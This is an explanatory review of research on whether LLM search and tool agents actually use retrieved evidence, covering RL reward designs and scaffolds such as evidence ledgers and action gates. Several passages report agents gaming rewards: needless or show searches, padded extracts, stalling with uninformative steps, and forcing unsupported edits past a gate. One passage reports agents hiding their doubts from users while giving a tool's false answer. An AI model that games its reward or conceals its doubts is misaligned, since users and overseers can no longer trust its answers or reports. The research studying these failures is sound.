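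Another approach is to hide the evidence the agent says it used, without changing its reasoning. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Seek Evidence*, built an agent that estimates the probability of a finding on a chest X-ray and can ask a tool for evidence. They took 77 cases in which the agent had adopted such evidence, masked the corresponding region of the image and ran the agent again. Its Brier score rose from 0.441 to 0.470. This score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better.

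Huang and colleagues say this proves that the evidence contributed to the decision, but the support is weak. They didn't mask other regions of the same size for comparison, so any damage to the image might have had this effect. They also describe the evidence score in this version of the agent as coming from a non-visual source, which makes it unclear how the masked region affected the score. The agent was also doing badly before the masking, since always answering 50% would score 0.25.

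Hiding evidence can also make an agent look less dependent on that evidence than it is, because other evidence may take its place. When Huang and colleagues tested the image tool by itself and masked the region it had chosen, it picked the next best region and returned almost the same score. *DataTrace* (2026) reports a similar problem with agents that trace faults in data systems. The researchers replaced each key piece of evidence with an access restriction message when the agent first reached it. This changed only a modest share of diagnoses, but the agent could sometimes find the same information elsewhere, and the researchers did not repeat runs without masking to measure how often diagnoses change by chance.

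Researchers can also corrupt what a tool returns. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied agents that answer questions about a large image by cropping parts of it. They blanked out the crops, replaced them with noise or with a different part of the image, or removed them. Two earlier agents, Pixel-Reasoner and DeepEyes, changed their final answers in only 1.0% to 5.8% of cases. Their own agent, CodeV, which they trained with a reward for useful crops, did so in 8.0% to 9.6%.

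Even without corruption, only 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's came with a crop that showed an object the question asked about. But these agents still had the original image, so an answer that stayed the same under corruption could still rest on real visual evidence. CodeV's written reasoning changed in 79% to 90% of cases, far more often than its answers, because it often reached the same answer another way.

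Text search gives a very different result. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) edited search results to replace the right answer with a plausible wrong one. Fourteen models adopted the wrong answer in 68.0% of cases on average. On questions they could answer correctly without tools, the rate was 56.4%, and 33% to 40% for four frontier models. These answers clearly depended on the search results, which is evidence that agents don't generally search just to appear to have done so.

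An experimenter also needs runs in which the tool returns no evidence, to separate dependence on the tool from memory. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) tests the same agent loop with accurate evidence, misleading evidence and no evidence. The difference in scores between accurate evidence and none measures how much the tool helps, and the difference between misleading evidence and none measures how much harm it can do. An agent that ignores its tool would score about the same in all three conditions.

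An agent can depend on a tool without weighing what the tool returns. All fourteen models in Yang and colleagues' study could identify Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered Albert II after reading the altered results. In some runs, an agent questioned the tool's output in its reasoning, and even stated the correct answer, then gave the tool's false answer without telling the user about its doubts.

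## What training rewards

Whether an agent ignores its documents or follows them too readily depends partly on its training. Developers often train search agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how this training can change when an agent searches, how it words its queries and how it uses the results. The simplest reward, called an outcome reward, depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

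### Different runs with the same reward

In a common training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model attempts the same question several times. Each attempt earns a reward R, here 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the method compares it with the rest of the group:

A = (R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes everything the model wrote in an attempt, including its queries, more likely if the advantage, A, is positive and less likely if A is negative.

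Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question. In the first, it finds the answer in a document. In the second, it already favours the answer, runs a search and ignores the results. In the third, it answers from memory without searching. In the fourth, it gives a wrong answer. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt an advantage of 0.5, so training reinforces all three equally. If the fourth attempt had also been right, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

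Outcome rewards can reward an agent that ignores the evidence it retrieves, which *Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives as their main weakness. The weakness is limited because, over many questions, outcome rewards favour agents that use evidence, provided that the evidence leads to more right answers. But on questions the model would get right anyway, it loses no reward by ignoring what it retrieves.

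An outcome reward also gives an agent no incentive to skip a search. In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Search-R1, which learned from outcome rewards. It searched on every question, although it could have answered 27.6% of them from memory. Khan and Bhuyan found that Search-R1's training did not detectably make its citations more faithful.

### Charging for searches

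Searches take time and money, so some developers subtract a small amount from the reward for each one. To see how this can go wrong, suppose an agent is right 60% of the time when it answers from memory and 70% of the time when it searches and follows the evidence. It can also search for show, answering from memory whatever the search finds. The table gives its average reward for each choice.

| Reward (invented figures) | Answer from memory | Search and follow the evidence | Search for show |
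|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if right, minus 0.15 for searching | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 1 if right | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 1 if right, minus 0.15 for searching, plus 0.10 if right and the answer relied on the evidence | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| 1 if right, plus 0.10 if right after any search | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.66 |

With the penalty for searching, the agent gets the most reward by guessing, even though searching would make it right more often. Removing the penalty makes searching the better choice, as does keeping it and adding a bonus of more than about 0.07 for relying on evidence. A bonus for any search also makes using evidence the best choice here, but an agent that hasn't learned to use evidence can still raise its reward from 0.60 to 0.66 by searching and ignoring the results.

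These figures assume that the agent treats all questions alike. Suppose its memory is right on 95% of familiar questions and 25% of unfamiliar ones, with equal numbers of each, and searching is still right on 70% of both. An agent that can tell them apart should answer the familiar questions from memory, scoring 0.95, and search on the others, scoring 0.55 after the 0.15 penalty for searching. It would average 0.75, compared with 0.60 for always answering from memory and 0.55 for always searching. The penalty therefore does less harm if the agent can detect when its memory is reliable.

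### Training the decision to search

AdaSearch trains that judgement separately. In the first stage, the model practises answering each question both from memory and with a search tool, and earns 1 for a right answer in either mode. The researchers then have it answer each training question K times from memory and calculate how often it succeeds:

p = (number of right answers) / K

A question is labeled as answerable from memory if p is at least 0.5. In the second stage, the model reasons about whether it can answer without searching, and earns a reward of 1 if its decision matches the label. The finished agent makes this decision first, then answers with or without searching.

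Lin and colleagues compared this with Search-R1 and with an agent whose reward for a right answer fell by 0.05 with each search. The table gives averages over seven question sets for Qwen2.5-3B, in percent.

| Training | Accuracy | Memory was right when the agent skipped the search | Unneeded searches skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 38.1 | 39.0 | 0.0 |
| Charge of 0.05 per search | 33.2 | 36.1 | 76.8 |
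| AdaSearch | 36.0 | 45.1 | 68.8 |

The agent penalized for searching lost about five points of accuracy because it often skipped searches it needed, much as in the invented case. AdaSearch recovered more than half of that loss. But when it judged its memory sufficient, its memory was wrong more than half the time, although on Llama-3.2-3B it was right in 53.0% of such cases. Raising the threshold on p above 0.5 made the agent search more and answer more accurately.

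An agent can earn every reward in this scheme without being open to evidence. The first stage uses an ordinary outcome reward for the search mode, and the second rewards the agent for predicting whether its memory is right. If the agent is confident in a wrong answer, it will choose the memory mode and never see a document that could correct it.

### Rewards for finding evidence

Another approach is to reward what the agent does during the search. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIGHT*, wanted to prevent what they call tunnel vision, where a poor early search leads the agent down a path from which it doesn't recover. After each search, their agent writes a short extract of the useful evidence. During training, the researchers measure how much the search result o raised the probability that the model gives to the correct answer y, given the history H so far:

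gain = log P(y | H, o) − log P(y | H)

If a result raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the gain is log 2, or about 0.69. When the gain is above 0.5, the training software starts an extra attempt from that point. When it is below 0, the software inserts a hint to work out what is missing and write a new query. It also inserts a hint when the agent repeats a query. The model isn't trained to write the hints, so it has to learn to respond as if they were there.

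For correctly formatted output, the reward is:

- F1 + 0.1 if the answer is at least partly right and the agent searched, where F1 measures the overlap in words with the correct answer.
- F1 alone if the answer is at least partly right and the agent didn't search.
- 0.2 if the answer is entirely wrong but the correct answer appears somewhere in the agent's extracts.

On Qwen2.5-3B, SIGHT averaged 37.3% accuracy with 1.71 searches per question, while Search-R1 averaged 32.4% with 2.18. The evidence reward contributed little to the accuracy gain. Accuracy was 36.5% without the reward and 36.9% without any extracts.

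An agent can earn either bonus without using what its searches return. If it already remembers the answer, it can run one unnecessary search and earn 1.1 instead of 1. The extract bonus requires only that the right words appear in text the agent wrote, not that they came from a document. The agent could therefore write several remembered candidates into its extracts and earn 0.2 whenever one of them is right.

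*Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Sathish, Ranjan et al., 2026) describes an agent that exploited a similar reward. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images using web searches. In one version, part of the reward depended on how well the agent's queries agreed with GPT-5's judgement of which queries were useful. The agent learned to search on 97.6% of test questions, compared with 80.3% for the baseline, because searching gave it more chances to earn this reward. It earned the reward only when its final answer was right, but this didn't prevent unnecessary searches on questions it could have answered correctly without them.

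The remedy was to have the model answer every training question once without tools. If it was right, training multiplied the main part of its reward by 0.1 whenever it later searched on that question. Adding this rule brought the search rate back down to 80.3%. With the full method, which also trained the agent to mark which search results were useful, the agent searched on 61.2% of questions and accuracy rose from 57.7% to 64.2%. However, one lucky guess could mark a question as not worth searching, and the agent would then lose most of its reward for checking that guess.

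### Rewards for relying on evidence

Search-G1 tries to reward a model for using evidence rather than for searching. It relies on two probes that read the model's activations. The first estimates the probability that the model could answer the question without searching. The second estimates the probability that its answer would change if the retrieved documents were deleted just before it answered. To train the second probe, the researchers delete the documents from a sample of runs, leave the model's reasoning in place and record whether the answer changes.

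A wrong answer earns less than any right one. Right answers earn:

- after searching: 1 + λ × d × (1 − b) − η × c
- without searching: 1 + α × b

Here c is 1 if the agent searched more than once and 0 otherwise, and λ, η and α are weights. For example, suppose λ is 0.5, α is 0.2 and the agent searches at most once. On an unfamiliar question (b = 0.1), an answer that relies on the documents (d = 0.9) earns about 1.41. If the agent searches but would have given the same answer anyway (d = 0.1), it earns about 1.05. On a familiar question (b = 0.9), answering directly earns 1.18, while an answer that relies on the documents earns about 1.05.

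On Natural Questions, a set of real user questions, the 7-billion-parameter version of Search-G1 was right 51.2% of the time with 1.86 searches per question, compared with 41.7% and 3.09 searches for Search-R1. To test whether the models relied on the documents they retrieved, Cheng and colleagues took answers that were correct after a search and replaced the fact that supported them. Search-G1 kept its old answer in 2.8% of cases and Search-R1 in 4.6%. By this measure, Search-R1 already followed its documents nearly all the time, which left little room for improvement.

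The researchers then removed parts of the reward one at a time and tested the agents on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that need several facts. Without the reward for reliance, the 7-billion-parameter agent searched 1.80 times per question instead of 2.50, and its score for responding appropriately to changed evidence fell from 0.978 to 0.829. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of the effect.

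The probes also had to be retrained as training changed the model. Without retraining, the AUC of the probe for reliance had fallen to about 0.6 by update 150, and the probe for closed-book answers was at chance. Retraining both every 25 updates kept their AUCs near 0.9 and 0.8, respectively.

In an independent check on 600 questions, human reviewers found that 36.0% of Search-G1's responses were both correct and supported by evidence, compared with 35.5% for an agent that GPT-5 had graded during training. The difference is well within the margin of error, so there is no sign that Search-G1's answers are better supported. Its advantage over that agent is that it doesn't need a large model to grade each run.

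An agent can earn this reward by accepting whatever a one-sided query returns, because deleting the returned page may well change its answer, which would make d high. The bonus applies only to right answers, so this habit raises the agent's reward as long as its guesses are usually right. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that an answer might also change simply because a log with its documents missing is unusual input for the model.

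### Rewards for declining to answer

With an ordinary outcome reward, a wrong answer earns the same as an admission that the evidence is insufficient, so an agent with nothing to go on might as well guess. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, give 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and an intermediate reward for abstaining. They first estimate the chance p that the model gets each training question right, and set the basic reward for abstaining to:

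r = 1 − p^γ

Any p below 0.05 counts as 0.05. The exponent γ, called the courage factor, is between 0 and 1, and lower values encourage the agent to answer. On a question with p = 0.3, abstaining earns 0.70 if γ is 1 but only about 0.21 if γ is 0.2. Answering earns 0.3 on average in both cases, so the agent should abstain when γ is 1 and answer when it is 0.2. With γ at 0.2, answering is better when p is above roughly 0.25. The training software also lowers r when the agent abstains more often than expected and raises it when the agent abstains too rarely.

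The researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter model first trained on 5,000 example searches. With γ at 0.2, it abstained on 19.2% of questions. Its wrong answers fell from 43.6% of all questions to 27.9%, while its right answers fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%. A fixed reward of 0.4 for abstaining was a worse tradeoff, since right answers fell to 46.9%.

When the model hadn't seen the example searches, a fixed reward of just 0.05 for abstaining made it abstain on 99.9% of questions. This is probably because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards when it calculates each attempt's advantage. If three attempts are wrong and one abstains, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0.05, and the abstention has an advantage of 1.5. A single right answer among three wrong ones has the same advantage. Early in training, when right answers are rare, a tiny reward for abstaining can therefore have as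 much influence as a full reward for being right. The model then stops attempting answers and never learns to search well.

Even the adjusted reward doesn't depend on what the agent has read. An agent could learn to recognise questions that look hard and decline them without a proper search. Abstaining reduces the number of bad guesses, but the agent could still give any answer it is sure of, whatever the documents contain, and abstain only when it has no answer in mind.

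### Agents that answer against their own beliefs

None of these methods calculates whether the agent had enough evidence when it answered. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) made this calculation possible in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* by training agents in games whose complete rules are available to a program. They call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs (RLVB).

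In one game, a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and the agent lifts one cup at a time. It finds a green cylinder under cup 1 and nothing under cup 3, so the red one is equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4. The agent can guess cup 4 now and be right half the time, or lift one of the two remaining cups first and be certain. On average, an outcome reward favours lifting another cup, but in any single game a lucky guess earns as much as a justified answer. GRPO also gives every step in a game the same advantage, so good early steps lose credit if the final guess is wrong.

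The program avoids this by using Bayes' rule to calculate the exact posterior b, the probability of each possible answer given everything the agent has observed. In these games each observation is either certain or impossible for a given answer, so the calculation simply removes the answers that the evidence has ruled out. A second program, the teacher, uses the posterior to compare answering now with the value of what each further step might reveal. The agent's reward for an action u is the logarithm of the probability that the teacher would choose it:

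R = log π*(u | b)

During training, the model writes several possible next turns at the same point in a game, and the method reinforces the ones with higher rewards. When the cylinder could still be under cup 2 or cup 4, lifting either cup gets a reward of about 0. Answering "cup 4" gets −7.42, which means the teacher would give that answer about 6 times in 10,000. That reward is the same whether or not the cylinder is under cup 4.

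Before each action, the agent also writes a line listing the answers it considers possible, such as "Possible: cups 2, 4". The main version of the reward doesn't depend on this line, but training changes the probability of the whole turn, so it can still affect how consistent the line and the action are.

The researchers trained three models that can read images, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters. HiddenGames contains new rounds of the seven games used in training. In Pro-Worlds, the agent moves a small window over a large picture and has to identify what the picture shows. RoboQuest consists of search and inspection tasks in simulated kitchens, where nobody can calculate an exact posterior. None of the agents trained on Pro-Worlds or RoboQuest. The table gives averages over the three models, in percent. Sufficient evidence is measured only on tasks that allow it.

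| | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, untrained | 24.7 | 17.4 | 34.7 |
| Accuracy, outcome reward with GRPO | 26.8 | 15.1 | 32.0 |
| Accuracy, outcome reward and an AI judge of beliefs | 30.9 | 20.4 | 49.1 |
| Accuracy, RLVB | 38.6 | 30.2 | 59.3 |
| Answered with sufficient evidence, untrained | 8 | 0.4 | 36 |
| Answered with sufficient evidence, RLVB | 51 | 12 | 74 |

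Evidence counted as sufficient when the leading answer's posterior probability reached 0.95 or, in RoboQuest, when the agent had met all the task's evidence requirements. RLVB agents also wrote the list of possible answers, unlike the untrained and GRPO agents in the table. Writing this list raised an untrained model's accuracy by an average of 3.8 points, compared with 17.1 points for RLVB.

The AI judge had the true answer and rewarded beliefs that matched it. In the cups game, it would therefore reward "cup 4" if the cylinder happened to be there and score "cups 2, 4" lower, even though only the second belief fits the evidence.

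Sin and colleagues then examined why RLVB worked. Untrained models that listed possible answers still answered on 3% to 68% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and their own list named several answers, depending on the model and benchmark. After training, this fell to between 0.1% and 2.2%. The trained agents kept going for longer when their lists named several answers, but they didn't choose more informative steps, and their lists weren't consistently more accurate. On HiddenGames, answering with more evidence raised accuracy by 26.7 points, but the trained agents were also less accurate at any given level of evidence, which lowered it by 8.5 points.

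Rewarding accurate lists didn't make the agents' answers more accurate. For one model, training with this reward alone left accuracy on HiddenGames unchanged and lowered it from 34.0% to 19.7% on RoboQuest. Adding the reward to the main one made the two Qwen3-VL models' lists more accurate on HiddenGames, but the agents also answered earlier and didn't become more accurate overall. They answered almost every time the list narrowed to one name, even when the evidence still allowed others.

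With the main reward alone, a wrong belief can still lead to a premature answer. In the tabletop games, which include the cups, agents whose lists contained only one answer gave it 78.5% of the time when the evidence was insufficient and 78.6% when it was sufficient. Training had taught them to follow the list, but not to check whether the evidence justified it. Wrong answers given with sufficient evidence rose from 2–4% of all games to 10–15%, mostly because agents misread the images.

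Some agents did check a single answer before giving it. In the cups game, one model lifted the cup it had named in 46 of 48 such checks. This is a good test because it shows directly whether the cylinder is there. Yet across these checks, when the named answer was wrong, the model repeated it in its next list 66% of the time. Searching longer can't correct a belief if the agent misreads the result. The hidden answers were also random, so no agent could have remembered one from training. The results therefore don't show whether this reward would help an agent give up a remembered answer.

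When the researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B with frequent updates to its practice games, it learned to delay its answer by taking steps that revealed nothing, such as turning on the spot in a maze, instead of looking for evidence. The penalty for such a step was only about 0.2 points in most games, compared with several points for answering too early. The training software also accepted any action within 3.0 points of the teacher's best one, so it could reinforce these empty steps as well as useful ones.

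The researchers tested three rules against this:

1. The teacher assumes that the agent reads its evidence correctly. Before, it asked for more steps when the agent's answers were unreliable.
2. Impossible actions, and steps that bring no evidence when a better action exists, score at least 3.5 points below the best action, so the software never reinforces them.
3. If every turn the agent proposes is unacceptable, the software adds the teacher's own turn as an example.

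With these rules, the share of steps that added evidence rose from 21.2% to 28.0% on HiddenGames. The share barely changed on the two benchmarks the agent hadn't trained on, staying at about 5% on Pro-Worlds and 22% on RoboQuest. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points on RoboQuest, and the changes on the other two benchmarks were small enough to be due to chance.

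## Agent designs that require evidence before commitment

Without retraining the model, developers can change the scaffold so that the agent must record its evidence, explore rival answers or pass a check before it acts. Some of these designs only keep a record for a person to inspect later. Others block an edit or answer until the required evidence is on record.

### Records that tie claims to evidence

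*LEDGER* (2026) describes a tracer that runs alongside an agent and builds a graph linking each conclusion to the actions, files and checks behind it. A reviewer can use the graph to trace a claim in the final report back to its evidence. The reviewer may notice an unsupported claim, but the tracer does not stop the agent from making one.

The same kind of record can be used to score agents. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 656 cases in which agents issue refunds, control smart homes or carry out similar operations. For each action, they listed the facts an agent must establish first. Before refunding a charge, for example, the agent must check the amount and confirm that the charge is a duplicate and still eligible for a refund. A program goes through the run and enters each fact in an evidence ledger, with the tool result it came from and the thing it describes.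 Reading that charge C1 was for $49.99 establishes nothing about charge C2, even if the amounts are the same. An agent that acts before all the required facts are in the ledger fails the case, even if the action was correct.

The agents never saw this ledger, so the results show how they act without a constraint. Lin's team tested five models, each in two scaffolds. When a case called for a single action, 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs that attempted one did so before the evidence was complete. When agents acted after the evidence was complete, nine of the ten model-scaffold combinations succeeded at least 93.2% of the time, and the tenth succeeded 83.3% of the time. Judging a proposed action was also much easier for the agents than investigating it. The same combinations scored 77.9% to 97.7% when they only had to allow, block or defer the action.

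An agent can also keep the record itself. In *AlphaBet* (2026), a forecasting agent enters each fact in a notebook, with one field for the outcomes it makes more likely and another for those it makes less likely. When later evidence overrides a fact, the agent marks the entry as superseded and may not delete it. The agent's step-by-step reasoning doesn't carry forward, so an early guess can't persist through it, though the guess can still affect what the agent writes down. Both fields may be empty, so an agent can follow the rules without ever recording anything against the outcome it favours.

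In *Track, Rank, Crack*, Liu (2026) requires the agent to write notes after every tool result, listing its confirmed facts with their sources, its candidate answers with the facts for and against each, and its open questions. The most important open question determines the next search. If any of the three parts is missing, the software doesn't run the next tool call. On MuSiQue questions that need four linked facts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53.1% with these notes, compared with 42.0% in an ordinary ReAct loop and 41.7% with an unstructured notepad.

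Most of the gain came from the list of facts, which scored 49.9% by itself. Adding the candidate answers without the open questions scored 48.9%. The notes therefore seem to have helped mainly by keeping the agent from losing evidence, with little sign that they made it fairer to rival answers. They can also preserve a mistake, because the agent may never retract a confirmed fact.

GLM-5 did worse when it followed the note-keeping routine inconsistently than when it didn't use the routine at all. It scored 37.8% on the same questions in the ordinary loop and 29.9% with the note-keeping instructions, which it followed on only about 15% of turns. Adapting the prompt to the model and adding a check that rejected incomplete notes raised its score to 48.9%.

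### Searching under rival hypotheses

In 1890 the geologist Thomas Chamberlin advised scientists to keep several working hypotheses at once so that they wouldn't grow attached to one. Richards Heuer, an American intelligence analyst, later developed the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst compares each piece of evidence with every explanation and tries to rule explanations out.

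*Explore Before Committing* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes HypoSearch, a system that gives each hypothesis its own search. HypoSearch first judges whether a question leaves several directions open. If so, a model proposes up to five hypotheses, and a separate agent starts from each. These agents can't see one another's work, and each may abandon its hypothesis if the evidence points elsewhere. Each returns a summary of its evidence, including contradictions and unresolved points. A final agent compares the summaries, then either answers or proposes refined hypotheses for another round. This agent decides for itself whether the evidence is sufficient, so nothing prevents it from answering too early.

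The design addresses searches that go wrong while the agent is still choosing a direction. These made up about 78% of failed runs on BrowseComp, compared with about 6% on GAIA. Runs that focused on specific candidates but rarely switched between them succeeded only 25% of the time.

The table gives accuracy in percent on BC-small, a subset of BrowseComp.

| Model | One search | Majority vote of five | Most confident of five | HypoSearch |
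|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.3 | 65.0 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 46.7 | 56.7 | 58.3 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.3 | 61.7 | 60.0 | 63.3 |

These scores are consistent with a set of 60 questions. If that is the size, HypoSearch beat the better of the two five-search methods by one question for each model, and at least four fifths of its gain over a single search came from searching several times. But it came first on all four benchmarks with all three models, so a small benefit from the hypotheses is plausible. It also used fewer tool calls than voting, with 132.5 per question on Kimi K2.5 compared with about 205. With fewer hypotheses, it sometimes did worse than voting, probably because a short list is more likely to leave out the right direction.

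Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, also separate their agents, but require each one to address the evidence against its own diagnosis. Their system traces software faults in Volvo's driverless haulage trucks. In early experiments, a single agent had fixated on causes suggested by the person who reported the fault. A model now rewrites the report to describe only the symptoms. Four agents work from this neutral version, and just one other sees the reporter's theory. Every hypothesis goes into a fixed form that software checks, and the form must have at least one entry for counter-evidence. An agent may enter that it found none, so it can satisfy the rule without a serious search.

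The researchers tested the system on 12 past incidents. In 10 of them, its top three hypotheses named a file that engineers had changed to fix the fault, compared with 8 for a single agent with the same model and tools. The system's median cost was $8.69 per incident, compared with $0.94 for the single agent. Two engineers rated the explanations. One accepted at least one of the top three in nine cases, and the other did so in four. Twelve incidents are too few to establish that the system performs better than the single agent, and the researchers did not test the counter-evidence rule separately.

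In one incident, a truck under a reduced speed limit stopped at a forbidden drop-off and, in some repeated runs, drove onto it. The reporter blamed the speed control, and all three of the single agent's hypotheses followed that theory. In the new system, an agent that hadn't seen the theory found the real fault. Briefly exceeding the limit switched off the search for dangerous terrain. The system ranked this diagnosis only third because it gives a higher rank to hypotheses that several agents reach independently.

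### Rules for changing a belief

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) introduces the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which limits the verdicts an agent can give. The agent registers each hypothesis with a starting probability and a testable prediction. After a test, it attaches the result and states a new probability with its reasons. For computations and analyses, the software accepts the new probability only if the agent certifies that the result is trustworthy. Otherwise it stores the result and keeps the old probability. It also rejects a verdict of "supported" when the probability is below 0.8 and a verdict of "refuted" when it is above 0.2. An agent that can't test a hypothesis any further may shelve it with an explanation.

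GPT-5.5 used the protocol to explain which crystal structures a fixed simulation of atoms favors. In one run, it assigned a textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, then lowered it to 0.14 after testing. It proposed a revised version at 0.58 and lowered that to 0.18. These refutations led it to a different explanation that became part of its final rule. A reader can follow these changes in the registry but would find them hard to follow in an ordinary log.

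The software doesn't check whether a change in belief is the right size. A fall in probability from 0.50 to 0.14 cuts the odds from 1 to about 0.16, which is justified if the evidence was about six times as likely with the hypothesis false as with it true. The protocol requires the new probability but not this likelihood ratio. Requiring the ratio too would give a reviewer a specific judgement to challenge.

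Takahara and Mizoguchi compared the agent with one that used the same model and research tools but made and revised plans instead. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. This contrast is partly due to the measure, because a call to the protocol's evidence tool counts as an update whenever the probability moves, and the planning agent had no such tool. The paper doesn't compare the quality of the two agents' answers.

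Every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as supported. The researchers point out that the agent may have been right to trust these hypotheses, or it may not have tested them severely enough. Under the certification rule, the agent certifies its own results, so it could also have kept a belief unchanged by declaring an unwelcome result untrustworthy. Weaker models had trouble using the protocol at all. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran computations but never attached the results to any of them.

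### Gates on actions

*Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces ECLoop, a gate for agents that repair software. The agent can read files, search and run diagnostic commands freely, but the gate checks every edit and the final submission. At the start, a language model reads the bug report and the structure of the code, then lists the observations the agent should make before each type of action. Software ties each observation to particular functions or files and discards any it can't match. It checks the rest against the log of commands and outputs, so the agent can't pass by claiming to have done the work.

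Suppose an online shop's function `round_price` turns 2.675 into 2.67, and customers complain that their invoices are a cent short. The model lists three conditions for an edit: reproduce the fault, view every function that calls the one being changed, and check the tax rules on rounding. No file in the project contains those rules, so the software drops the third condition. The agent reads `round_price` and proposes to change how it rounds. The software can look up the callers, `invoice_total` and `tax_report`, only after this proposal.

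| Attempt to edit `round_price` | New evidence in the log | Still missing | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | The reproduced fault, `invoice_total`, `tax_report` | Holds the edit |
| Second | The reproduced fault, `invoice_total` | `tax_report` | Holds the edit |
| Third | None | `tax_report` | Holds the edit |
| Fourth | None | `tax_report` | Allows the edit and records what is missing |

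After each hold, the gate reports what is missing, and the agent can investigate, change its proposal or try something else. The limit of three holds for the same target keeps the agent from getting stuck on a condition that is irrelevant or impossible to meet. The limit also lets a persistent agent get an unsupported edit past the gate, though a reviewer can see that this happened.

If the agent had opened `tax_report` after the second attempt, the gate would have allowed the third attempt. Suppose the code in that file shows that tax reports need the old rounding. A careful agent would then change `invoice_total` instead, but the gate would also allow an agent to ignore what it read and make the original edit.

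Xu's team tested ECLoop on the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified, with two models in two scaffolds. The table shows the percentage of issues each combination solved.

| Model and scaffold | Without ECLoop | With ECLoop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, mini-swe-agent | 56.2 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, Codex CLI | 40.4 | 50.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5, mini-swe-agent | 75.8 | 80.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5, Codex CLI | 74.8 | 79.8 |

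For GPT-5-mini in mini-swe-agent, the gate led to 68 new successes and 9 new failures. Such failures typically occurred when the agent used up its three holds and then made an unsupported edit. In the same scaffold, both models scored slightly lower when they instead reviewed and revised their finished patches up to three times. ECLoop used 1.4% to 12.1% fewer tokens because it prevented some unproductive work after premature edits.

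On a sample of 100 issues, GPT-5-mini solved 68 with the full system. It solved 63 without the running reminders of what was missing, and 58 when it had the reminders but the gate never blocked an action. Blocking therefore seems to matter more than reminding, although the sample is small. The model that drives the agent also writes the conditions, so it may overlook the same thing twice. If it assumes from the bug report that the fault is in one function, it may never list evidence that would point to another.

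Other designs fix the requirements before the investigation begins. *Omni-Decision* (2026) describes an agent that breaks a question into a checklist of needs before its first tool call. An unresolved contradiction in the agent's records blocks an answer, but the agent must first recognise the contradiction and record it. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) requires an answer to come with a certificate that gives each value, the tool results behind it and the calculation that produced it. Separate software holds the requirements, and the agent can't rewrite them during the run. *PRIME* (2026) applies a similar rule to reviewing reports: the agent's conclusion must satisfy a program fixed before the first check.

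Fixing the requirements early prevents an agent from lowering its standards once it favours an answer, but it doesn't ensure that the evidence is true. Both papers acknowledge that their checks compare an answer with the record, not with the outside world, so a false tool result can still pass if the agent uses it correctly.

### Actions that improve the evidence

A gate can detect that evidence is missing, but the agent also needs a way to obtain it. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) proposes designing agents around epistemic actions. The term comes from cognitive science and refers to actions that improve the basis for a choice without directly advancing the task, such as turning over a Rubik's cube to see the hidden side. An agent might acquire missing evidence by searching, transform what it has by arranging it in a table, or probe a system by changing one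 factor and observing the response.

The proposal extends the rule for valuing another search to any epistemic action, so the agent can compare these actions by their value minus their cost. If no action is worth its cost, the agent commits immediately. The agent can choose only from the actions its designer has provided. If it can only search, it can't run an experiment to get a result that nobody has published, however well it estimates the value of doing so.

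The proposal includes no experiments, but tests using the simulated organisms that Gogleva and colleagues built provide some support for it. Models that already had all the experimental results diagnosed faults much better once they could compare those results with the ones expected from each fault.

### The cost of requiring more evidence

An agent that has to justify its answer may keep checking until it runs out of turns. Without a deadline, Liu's note-keeping agent used up its 20 turns on 24.7% of the four-fact questions, compared with 17.8% for the ordinary loop. In 92% of these unfinished runs, the right answer was already in the agent's history. Liu therefore added an instruction to answer from the notes, which the agent receives from turn 14 if it has at least two confirmed facts. Unfinished runs fell to 11.1%, and accuracy rose from 49.1% to 53.1%. The same instruction made almost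 no difference to the ordinary loop.

The results suggest that much of the extra checking was needed, although Liu describes it as needless. With the instruction, the agent answered 13.6 more questions per hundred but got only 4 more right. This comparison is rough, because the instruction also interrupted runs that would have finished without it. Still, the right name can appear in a retrieved document before the agent has any good reason to choose it.

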